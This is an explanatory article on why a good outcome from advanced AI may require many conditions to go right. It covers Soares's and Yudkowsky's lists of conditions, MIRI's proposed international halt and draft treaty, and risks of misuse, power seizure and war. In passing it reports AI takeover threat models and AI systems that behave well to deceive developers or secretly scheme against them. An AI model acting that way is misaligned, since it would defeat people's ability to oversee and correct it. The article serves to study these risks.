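# Arguments that a good outcome from advanced AI requires many things to go right

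## What does it mean that a good outcome from AI requires many things to go right?

Some people are pessimistic about advanced artificial intelligence because they think a good outcome for humanity requires several separate successes: engineers have to learn how to build AI systems that do what people intend, governments have to oversee those systems competently, no careless developer can build advanced AI first, nobody can use the technology to cause mass harm, and the world has to stay safe afterwards. Someone who is fairly hopeful about each of these may still have to accept a low chance of getting them all. Most people who make this argument have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

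In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a version of the argument to correct a misunderstanding of his views. He put the chance of ruin from AGI within current lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that survival is a narrow target. People who heard his estimate had supposed he thought ruin would require a long run of unlikely events, and they could not see how he was so sure of it.

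### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

An argument is conjunctive if the outcome requires all of several conditions to hold, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough.

A traveller who has to catch a bus, then a train, then a plane, with no later service if she misses one, will arrive only if she makes all three connections. Arriving is therefore conjunctive, while getting stranded is disjunctive because one missed connection is enough to cause it. If she has a 90% chance of making each connection, and delays are independent of each other, she has about a 73% chance of arriving. Her chance of getting stranded is more than one in four, even though she is likely to make any given connection.

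*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the general rule. A conjunctive outcome, which requires all of its conditions, can be no more probable than the least probable of them. A disjunctive outcome, which requires only one, can be no less probable than the most probable of them. The entry treats both models as simplifications, since a real disaster might require either two things together or a third alone.

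If survival is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all go right, then ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one failure is enough to cause it. This is why pessimists so often use the word "disjunctive" when arguing that many things have to go right. Sotala's *Disjunctive scenarios of catastrophic AI risk* catalogues different routes to disaster, any one of which could suffice. It lists, for instance, several ways for an AI system to become dangerously capable and several ways for it to gain autonomy. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) similarly supposes that the transition to AGI has gone very badly within the next decade or so, and looks for the scenarios that could have led there.

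However, *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that one can break any event into as many "ands" or "ors" as one likes, so the labels settle less than they seem to. It then breaks AI catastrophe into "ands". For one AGI project to cause doom directly, four things have to happen: the system must have incentives to take over, its developers must fail to align it, it must get access to resources in the real world, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. Its guesses are 35% for the incentives, then 25%, 75% and 80% for the rest, each conditional on the earlier ones, which multiply to 5.25%. On this breakdown, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the four doesn't happen.

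But there will probably be many AGI projects, and one catastrophe is enough. The same author puts the chance of doom across all of them at about 25%. Six independent projects at 5.25% each would give a combined risk of 28%, although the author expects the risk per project to fall with practice and the outcomes to be closely linked. A risk that is conjunctive for one project therefore becomes disjunctive for the whole series. The odds depend on which conditions an author picks and how likely each of them is, not on whether the argument is framed as conjunctive or disjunctive.

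### The basic form of the argument

Stripped down, the pessimistic argument has three steps.

1. A good outcome from advanced AI needs conditions A, B, C, D and E all to hold.
2. Each of the five is uncertain.
3. So the chance that all five hold is well below the chance of any one of them taken alone.

Different authors use the letters to stand for different conditions. Soares, for example, has a much longer list and leaves out misuse. The five success conditions below cover most of what such lists contain.

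- A, technical alignment: developers know how to give powerful AI systems the aims they intend, so that the systems do not act against people.
- B, adequate governance: governments, companies and international bodies set rules that match the danger, and enforce them.
- C, no reckless actor: nobody who is able to build a dangerous system goes ahead without the necessary precautions.
- D, no catastrophic misuse: nobody in command of an obedient AI system uses it to kill on a vast scale or to seize power over everyone else.
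- E, a stable aftermath: once advanced AI exists, the world reaches a lasting state in which no later actor or system is likely to cause catastrophe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system pursues something else, which is different from an ordinary malfunction. The usual argument that this is dangerous is that power and resources help with nearly any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend this reasoning as credible but say that nobody has yet established it.

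Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI system that obeys them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking a power grid, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

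Alignment and the absence of misuse count as two conditions because achieving one does not guarantee the other, and may even make it harder. An operator who wanted to rule the world would be greatly helped by an AGI that reliably carried out their wishes, but could not carry through such a plan with one that ignored instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They also think that alignment methods which avoid this are possible in principle, so how much the two goals conflict depends on the method.

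Governance is a separate requirement for a similar reason. Shah and colleagues describe technical solutions as only half of what is needed, and they want wider agreement on standards so that competition does not push developers into a race to the bottom on safety. They also recognise what they call structural harms, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and which no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would have prevented. Even a laboratory that perfectly aligned its own models would not prevent these harms.

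### The arithmetic, and where to dispute it

Suppose that each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding and that they are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five hold rises to 59%, which still leaves about two chances in five that at least one fails. To be 90% confident that all five hold, one would need to be about 98% confident in each.

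The argument uses no mathematics beyond this multiplication, and nobody disputes the arithmetic. Critics can challenge the list of conditions, the probability assigned to each, or the way the probabilities are combined.

Some requirements on a list may be unnecessary, and some may repeat others. Conditions B and C above overlap, because one of the main jobs of governance is to restrain reckless developers. Anyone who gives each of them a separate 80% may be counting one difficulty twice, which would make the overall estimate too low. Dangers that look distinct can overlap too. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control. A list may also leave out a requirement, which would make the estimate too high.

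The chance that every condition holds depends more on how likely each one is than on how many there are. Ten conditions with a 99% chance each still have about a 90% chance of all holding, so a long list is evidence of a low chance only if its items are seriously in doubt. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* makes this its main objection to Soares. The author grants that many of his conditions are far from certain, but gives a chance of more than 95% that some workable plan exists for using early AGI to prevent disaster, provided that the other conditions hold. The author also thinks another condition, that people working on alignment have a central part in how AGI is developed, has basically come true already. Adding conditions this likely to the list barely lowers the overall chance.

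As for the combination, simple multiplication assumes independence, and the true figure is higher if the successes tend to come together.

### Three meanings of "good outcome"

Which things must go right also depends on what counts as a good outcome, and writers on AI risk use at least three standards. The lowest is that humanity does not go extinct. A more demanding one is that people do not permanently lose control over their future. The most demanding is that the future comes close to the best humanity could have achieved.

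Much of the literature uses the term "existential catastrophe", which falls between the last two and means either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and distinguishes this from loss of control. One premise of his argument is that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. A further premise, which someone could reject, is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power. He wants to avoid disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them.

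The standards can also differ in the other direction. If a small group used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else permanently, humanity would have survived and humans would, strictly speaking, still be in control. Yet most people would say that nearly everyone had lost their prospects. Condition D needs to exclude only mass killing for a reader who cares only about extinction, but for a reader who cares about existential catastrophe, it must also exclude permanent tyranny, which is harder to guarantee.

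Estimates by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, show how much the chance of a good outcome can depend on what counts as good, even when one person makes all the estimates. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks his figures down. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, which need not kill most people, and a further 9% chance of mass death without a takeover, for instance through more destructive wars. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. These rough guesses imply an 80% chance that most people stay alive, a 69% chance of avoiding both mass death and takeover, and a 54% chance of avoiding every kind of irreversible mess.

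The highest standard adds conditions of another kind. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares futures with a "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of that value, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. It then describes a world that many readers would accept as utopia, with a hundred billion happy and free people, no war and a restored natural environment. It argues that this world might still have lost most of the value open to it if it also contained vast numbers of digital minds and the law treated them as property. On an ordinary reading, none of conditions A to E rules this out.

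To show how easily such losses add up, Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of separate factors, each drawn at random from between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and a future needs only 0.034 to rank in the top quarter. The model multiplies values rather than probabilities, but as in the 80% example, a poor score on one factor lowers the whole product. It relies on a demanding scale of value, on which any guaranteed future that falls short of "mostly great" is worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view does not seem intuitively obvious, and someone who would refuse the coin toss has reason to think that good futures are easier to reach than they claim.

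A very small target can still be a likely one if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series, illustrates this with aircraft. Hardly any of the possible ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet powered flight is common because engineers were trying to achieve it. Similarly, survival, Soares's narrow target, would be improbable if events were random, because it takes up a small part of the space of outcomes. But if people are steering, the odds depend on how well they steer, and Soares is pessimistic largely because he thinks they steer badly.

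## What do the pessimists say must go right?

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, lists about fifteen things that must go right for humanity to survive AGI. He sorts them into three groups: the state of the world, technical alignment, and the internal workings of the organisation that reaches AGI first. He calls the list a toy model, cruder than his actual views, and warns that none of the three groups is complete.

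If several groups will eventually be able to build AGI, and a misaligned AGI would be ruinous, a careful group can't save the world just by building a safe one. It has to use its AGI to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this a pivotal act. Soares's list assumes that survival depends on such an act, and many of his conditions make sense only as steps towards it.

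### The state of the world

First, there must be some use of AGI that would prevent the destruction of the world, and an early system that people could realistically align must be powerful enough to carry it out. These requirements conflict because a more powerful system is better able to stop other projects but harder to align. If every system powerful enough for the job is too hard to align, nothing the builders do afterwards can help.

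A leading organisation must also know of such a plan and accept it. A company might build a well-aligned AGI and only sell access to it, leaving its competitors free to build a dangerous one.

The organisation then needs enough time to work out how to build AGI, work out how to build a kind that people can align, and then build, align and deploy it. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that a single organisation is able to build AGI several years before anyone else can, or that all the organisations able to build it are cautious, friendly and careful not to put much pressure on each other. In a close race, a group that stops to do the alignment work may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

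Finally, Soares says governments must not "flail around" in ways that prevent a public or private group from saving the world with AGI. They only need to leave a competent group able to act, even if they regulate badly or don't understand the problem.

### Technical alignment

Soares also says that some people must see technical alignment as their job, and that their work must be a central input into how AGI is developed and deployed, because a solution won't protect anyone if the builders ignore it. These researchers must also notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. This is probably the most demanding condition on the list, because overlooking even one lethal problem leaves them no better off than if they had solved none.

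Alignment researchers' work also has to be productive. Soares complained in 2022 that these researchers were a tiny part of the AI field and that most of them did not even seem to be trying to tackle the problems he considers lethal.

Alignment must also be a problem that many people can work on at once, combining what they find. Some problems instead require a long series of steps that researchers can only take one at a time, so hiring more people does little to speed up the work. If alignment turns out to be like this, the field will need a great deal of time however much money it has.

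Lastly, Soares argues that either researchers must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study, or the world must avoid deploying a misaligned AGI until they finish. Otherwise, people would be relying on a system whose problems they were still discovering.

### Inside the organisation

Even if researchers solve alignment, the people who control the first AGI have to use the solution. Soares says they must "care in the right ways". His example of caring in the wrong way is a team that wants to raise its AGI with kindness and believes that any attempt to give it human values would only make it hate people. Such a team might mean well and still deploy a system that kills everyone.

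The organisation must be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, quite possibly while its own experts disagree and while it is under immense social and time pressure. Rob Bensinger and his colleagues argue in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the danger for general readers, that money would not fix this. Whoever set up a crash programme to solve alignment would need to pick out the few people with good judgment from many others with strong incentives to exaggerate, to themselves as well as to regulators, how promising their proposals are. The programme's leaders would also have to be willing to reject every proposal if all of them were bad. MIRI believes too few such people exist at present.

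Someone inside the organisation must also spot warning signs, and may need a great deal of standing with colleagues before anyone acts on them.

Soares's remaining conditions are about secrecy. The team must not split up in a way that carries the technology to other organisations, and it must not leak the technology by accident or on purpose. Before it reaches AGI, it must also avoid leaking the ideas behind AGI, since unpublished insights help keep it ahead. In Soares's example, a larger lead might give a team three years to solve alignment after it reaches AGI, while a smaller one would give it six months. A leak is therefore harmful because it undermines the condition about time.

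### The 90% figure and why it leaves out misuse

Soares uses the list to explain the kind of difficulty he has in mind, and he does not reach his figure of over 90% for ruin by multiplying probabilities. He gives no probability for any single item, and he accepts that the items tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on how competent humanity is. He also says that some of them can make up for others. A good enough technical solution might work even in a badly run team. Humanity could also conceivably avoid the problem by first learning to copy human brains into software, though he is pessimistic about that too.

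The figure covers only misalignment. Soares says he could have added a list of possible disasters from misuse, but that these would arise only after humanity had overcome all the other obstacles. If it had, he would feel fairly optimistic that the people in charge were reasonable, and he considers the remaining risk much more moderate and tractable.

This makes sense if alignment is as hard as Soares thinks, since anyone who manages to align an AGI will probably belong to an exceptionally careful and well-run group. If alignment is easy, a reckless or power-hungry group could manage it too, and we would have much less reason to trust whoever ends up in charge. Someone who thinks Soares exaggerates the technical problem should therefore not share his optimism about misuse on these grounds.

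A commenter called titotal, replying to Soares, objected that the list rests on an unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Titotal thought this quite unlikely, and added that an AI system could do things people don't want without driving them extinct. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is easy to exceed. He argued that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and that the program AlphaGo Zero took about three days of playing against itself to surpass what people had learned about the board game Go in 2,500 years. He called the Go result a strong hint about science, not a proof, because science, unlike Go, requires data from the physical world.

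This exchange matters because if people had a fair chance of stopping an early misaligned system, they could often recover from failing one of Soares's conditions, and survival would no longer require meeting them all.

### Yudkowsky's list of lethalities

Earlier that summer Yudkowsky had published a longer list, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, and Soares says he mostly agrees with it. Most of its 43 numbered points are reasons why some approach to alignment would fail, so they mainly add detail to Soares's requirement that researchers see every lethal problem in advance. Five of Yudkowsky's claims do serve as conditions for success.

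1. Developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive to learn from the first failure of a system able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries humanity would find out what works within a hundred years.
2. They must do it within a time limit. He supposes that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
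3. They must align a system powerful enough for a pivotal act. His example is an AI system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not recommend this, and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power would be necessary.
4. Alignment must carry over from training to dangerous situations. Developers can't let a system try to kill people and then correct it, so they have to train it where it can do no harm and hope that its good behaviour lasts. He expects some problems, such as a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, to appear only in very capable systems.
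5. People must look for the fatal flaws in their own plans without waiting for someone else to point them out. Yudkowsky says that a civilisation likely to survive would have a written plan by now, and that humanity has none.

Yudkowsky's standard for success is very low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he says, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) in six months. He is pessimistic because he thinks people will have little time and few attempts.

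Yudkowsky is much gloomier about the need for a pivotal act than *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, which treats it as nearly certain that a workable plan exists. He says there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning none that a passively safe system could perform. If a safe and simple act could stop every other AGI project, he argues, people could do it now without AI. This is a good reason to think that the system would have to do something people cannot yet do, but a weaker reason to think that any such system must be too dangerous to align. The second conclusion also depends on his claim that an AI system cannot be brilliant at one hard task without also being capable of harmful ones. Researchers who expect AI to advance gradually tend to doubt that anyone needs either a pivotal act or success on the first try.

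### Six conditions for a single project

Yudkowsky set out similar conditions on the organisation earlier and more exactly than Soares. He wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky 2022) in November 2017, after an AI researcher heard him complain that there was no good AGI project to join and asked what one would look like. MIRI released it in May 2022. For each condition, he describes several levels of performance, which mostly run from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent".

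| Condition | What an "adequate" project has |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and staff see only the information they need |
| Operational security | Even a major government could not quietly steal the system without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff put not harming humanity first, and mean the technology to benefit everyone in the long run |
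| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of anyone else |

The levels differ widely. "Token" security means that random people cannot wander through the building, while "adequate" security means guards, staff who have passed government-style background checks, and a server room with no connection to the outside world.

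Yudkowsky sets the standard so high because he expects that, after a project first builds AGI, at least a year will pass before anyone can align the system well enough to use it for a pivotal act. During that time, anyone with a copy of the code could strip out its safety features, run it at full power and destroy the world. If several governments stole the code, he thinks at least one would probably fail to understand the danger, and all of them would fear one another. He thinks even leaked ideas could be fatal, and guesses that a rival could use them to build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour.

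A project meets each condition only as well as its weakest part does. Yudkowsky points out that if a project with adequate secrecy merges with one whose secrecy is only "improving", the combined project's secrecy is only "improving". The same goes for security, since merging with a less strict organisation brings in unvetted people.

He considers alignment mindset the hardest condition to meet, because people who lack it can't tell what they are missing. He offers no test that an outsider could apply, and in 2017 he wrote that getting it essentially required trusting him or Soares, though he would not rule out a project under the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. This weakens the argument, because if only he and a few colleagues can judge the condition, outsiders can't tell how far real projects fall short of it.

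The fourth condition covers some of what Soares leaves out. Yudkowsky expects the people in command of the first AGI to hold a veto over everything anyone later does with such technology. If they used it badly, he thinks the result could be worse than extinction. For example, someone might decide that minds running on computers are not people, leaving almost all future minds without civil rights. He therefore wants safeguards on the character of whoever is in charge, whereas Soares simply assumes they would be reasonable.

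In a 2017 summary of its strategy, which Bensinger quotes in the comments on Yudkowsky's list, MIRI gave such a project a central place. It reasoned that a good long-run future would require a stable period in which humanity could think, and that someone would have to end the immediate danger from AI to make that period possible. MIRI thought the most likely means was new technology developed with the help of an AGI of strictly limited abilities. Building that AGI safely would take a project that met all six conditions, was ahead of its rivals and understood its own system in detail. The field would also already have had to steer towards designs that are easy to understand. MIRI called this its "mainline" success scenario, meaning the route it found most plausible. It did not believe that any project then met the conditions.

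By 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had lost confidence in its own part of the plan. Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves.

### Bensinger's ten reasons

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) condenses the case into ten points. The first four are Bensinger's reasons for thinking AGI would be deadly by default. He expects an AGI that can do science to overtake human scientists almost at once. He also applies the usual argument about power and resources to plans themselves, and concludes that nearly any plan to do something superhumanly difficult would kill people along the way. He argues that current methods produce systems whose plans would be more like random ones than like those of very clever humans. He also argues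 that raising an AI system like a child would not make it kind, because human kindness depends on complicated machinery in the brain.

Bensinger's other six points are reasons he thinks people are unlikely to prevent this. AGI may be only five or fifteen years away. Nobody knows how to align it. Software that has to be reliable usually takes far longer to build than software that doesn't, and it fails in ways its designers did not foresee. Neither AI researchers nor the wider world take the danger seriously. Developers can train a system's behaviour but can't directly design its goals. They also can't do things that he thinks a safe civilisation could do, such as check that an AI system designing tiny machines is thinking about nothing outside one particular room.

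Bensinger thinks that people could deal with any one of these difficulties on its own, but that together they make the situation very dark. He does not claim that all ten points must be true for the risk to be high. To explain why others find his conclusion so strange, he quotes Jack Rabuck, who had listened to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Yudkowsky. Rabuck noticed that each man saw the other as making the extraordinary claim. Patel thought that extinction required a long series of events, so that preventing any one of them would save humanity, while Yudkowsky thought that survival required such a series.

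Bensinger concedes that neither picture is conclusive. He points out that NASA's rocket launches usually succeed, even though each one needs many things to go right at once. The comparison is less reassuring if Yudkowsky is right that alignment must work on the first critical try, because engineers learned to build reliable rockets partly by studying ones that had failed.

Time seems to be the condition that matters most to Bensinger. He says he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, because people could then gradually deal with the other difficulties.

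### From a careful project to an international halt

MIRI now asks for time. Since changing its strategy in 2024, it has tried to persuade governments and the public that a global halt is needed, according to its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026). MIRI says in *The Problem* that its research leaders would put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Soares's similar figure from 2022 was his overall estimate, whereas this one applies only if governments fail to respond that way.

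MIRI has also stopped asking for a better team to build superintelligence. It now argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whether a company or an army built it, and whether in a democracy or a dictatorship. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online resources for Chapter 13, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development the only real path forward.

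The change is smaller than it looks, because *A List of Lethalities* already made an exception for a halt of this kind. Yudkowsky wrote that if the leading groups all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In an earlier conversation, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that even a handful of major governments could not save humanity unless they were willing to start nuclear wars to stop others from building AGI. He and MIRI now want governments to control both hardware and software, by force if necessary.

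The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It proposes a halt until AI development can go ahead without risks such as extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join them. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* sets out the draft's main rules.

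- Developers would have to report any training run of more than 10²² operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Nobody could carry out a run of more than 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than ten times that amount.
- Countries would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
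- An international body would restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier.
- Members could respond to attempts to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks.

The book is stricter about chips. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor any cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, and to make it illegal to publish research into more powerful AI techniques. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, describes many of its thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

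A halt also needs several things to go right. The American and Chinese governments must both come to believe in the danger and trust each other's inspections. The inspectors must find hidden chips and secret research. Other countries must join, or the members must stop them without setting off a larger war. All of this must happen before anyone builds a system too capable to control. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book's online answers to readers that nobody knows where that threshold lies. These requirements replace most of what Soares asked of the leading organisation in 2022, but his technical conditions remain, since the halt is meant to give researchers time to meet them.

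MIRI's best evidence that a halt is feasible is that a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Governments have also limited nuclear weapons by treaty for decades, though with mixed results. Few countries have nuclear weapons, but North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty and built them anyway. In MIRI's view, a single such failure with superintelligence would be fatal.

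Political will is harder to find. MIRI replies that governments often lack the will to act until suddenly they have it, and that a crisis or near miss might change their minds. In 2022 Soares dismissed the hope that an alarming AI failure would make people take the danger seriously as wishful thinking. He and Yudkowsky now say such warnings may come but will be useful only if people prepare for them.

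MIRI has not persuaded most of its own field. Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* describes it as increasingly isolated within AI safety, and notes that leading developers train their systems on tens of thousands of chips, compared with the book's limit of eight. Some developers have moved slightly towards MIRI's position. The AI company Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, though it did not call for a pause. MIRI welcomed the statement.

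The halt would also have to last. MIRI says alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, which implies a halt of many decades. The draft treaty would let a country withdraw on twelve months' notice, although the other members could use that year to try to make sure it lacked the means to build superintelligence. Successive governments in both the United States and China would have to keep choosing the halt for as long as the research took.

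## What else must go right once AI systems are aligned?

Suppose developers solve the technical problem, and every advanced AI system does what the people in charge of it want. Those people might still want terrible things, or reasonable things that together lead to a terrible result.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name four catastrophes that any AI policy has to avoid: loss of control to misaligned systems, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. Alignment would prevent only the loss of control. Barnett and Scher give the views of their team, MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which are not necessarily those of MIRI as a whole.

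Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to build the technology that MIRI wants to halt, but he doesn't think alignment is enough either. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes five risks to civilisation. According to UIC Law Library's critical commentary, *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, these include bioweapons and "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Amodei considers technical safety methods vital, but he also wants governments to protect economic fairness and democratic stability.

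Barnett and Scher rate how much risk of each catastrophe four broad policies carry. Under a halt, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work anywhere and eventually use it. Under a national project, the United States races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Under light regulation, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under mutual sabotage, states keep one another's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

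| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgement, and follow mostly from how they describe each policy. If developers have solved alignment, the first column no longer matters, but no policy scores low in all the other columns. A national project keeps AI away from terrorists, but it alarms rival countries and gives one government enormous power. Light regulation lets AI spread to people who will misuse it. Even the halt, which Barnett and Scher favour, gets a middling rating for lock-in, and they accept that someone could abuse a worldwide off switch for authoritarian ends.

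### Catastrophic misuse

Few people want to kill on a vast scale, and most of those who do lack the skill. An obedient AI system could supply that skill. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI could make biological weapons, because groups of very capable people already can and an AGI is by definition at least as capable. At present, would-be attackers also need laboratory experience and equipment, which a chatbot can't give them. Robots that could do the laboratory work would remove much of that obstacle.

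Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite preliminary work from 2023 which suggested that language models may make dangerous pathogens easier to obtain. But in two later studies, people with a language model and the internet did not come up with significantly more workable plans for a biological attack than people with the internet alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite evidence from developers in 2025 which suggests that newer models do help. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users, including hostile governments, keep finding ways round the training. Safeguards have to stop all of these users, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

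Whether this leads to catastrophe depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Windows on Theory expects defenders to come out ahead in cybersecurity. Companies now neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features bring in more money than repairs. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies can afford both, and a small hospital that could never afford security staff can have AI agents monitor its network around the clock.

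The author is less sure about biology. Openly available models keep improving, so restricting the topics that commercial models cover can only delay misuse. He wants governments to use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and produce vaccines faster. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be enough, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. The two sides largely agree on the facts. If Barnett and Scher are right about biology, safety requires keeping the most capable systems away from nearly everyone, and good defences in other areas won't make up for failing to do so.

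### Seizure of power by a small group

Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire and officials to process arrests, and any of these people may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AI systems could take over much of this work. Windows on Theory gives the example of a tax authority staffed by AI agents that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents.

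Other checks on power could weaken. Lawmakers wrote existing laws without anticipating the forms of mass surveillance that AI makes possible, such as identifying people from supposedly anonymous data. Legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, and may be unable to restrain a government that uses it to act much faster than they can. A few people with access to the best models could also gain a large advantage over everyone limited to weaker ones.

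People outside government could also be responsible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think AI designers are the most straightforward case, since they have the skill and access to retrain a safe system for their own ends. A dictator could coerce them into doing it. A thief who copied the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, would be in much the same position as the designers.

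One proposed defence against illegitimate concentrations of power is to give AI systems good enough characters to refuse to help. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a section on avoiding such concentrations. Windows on Theory supports the aim but thinks that relying on the AI's character is doomed. A model on a classified network sees little of the outside world and may have no way of knowing that its task is part of a coup. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules and seldom refuse. The author would rather give powerful AI to the press, the public and the bodies that oversee government. This could work, but only in a country whose legislature, courts and press are still independent enough to use the AI.

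### War between states with advanced AI

Aligned AI could lead to war by changing what governments expect to happen if they wait. A country that thinks its rival will soon have an unbeatable military advantage has a reason to attack first. So does a country that has such an advantage and expects to lose it. Barnett and Scher worry in particular about new weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and Windows on Theory notes that a nuclear power might be tempted to use its arsenal before defences against it become too good. These dangers exist even if AI systems follow orders, and a general who could count on them to do so would, if anything, be more confident that a first strike would work.

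Mutual sabotage is meant to prevent such a race, but it requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. Barnett and Scher say this balance holds fairly well while training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. It might fail if developers found a way to use far fewer.

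Windows on Theory describes how a war might start. People blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. The backlash slows data centre construction, and companies reserve their limited computing power for the richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and restricts all new models to AI research and national security. Rumours spread about what the secret systems can do, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and it strikes.

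The author expects AI to turn out well, but guesses that if it doesn't, the cause will be a combination of connected problems like this one. In his story, the misuse is limited and the economy survives. Someone checking each condition separately shortly before the war might have concluded that all of them held. A list of conditions can therefore understate the danger if people use it to check only for outright failures.

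### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without a war, a coup or a hostile AI system. People would gradually lose influence over the economy, government and other systems they depend on as present trends and incentives continued.

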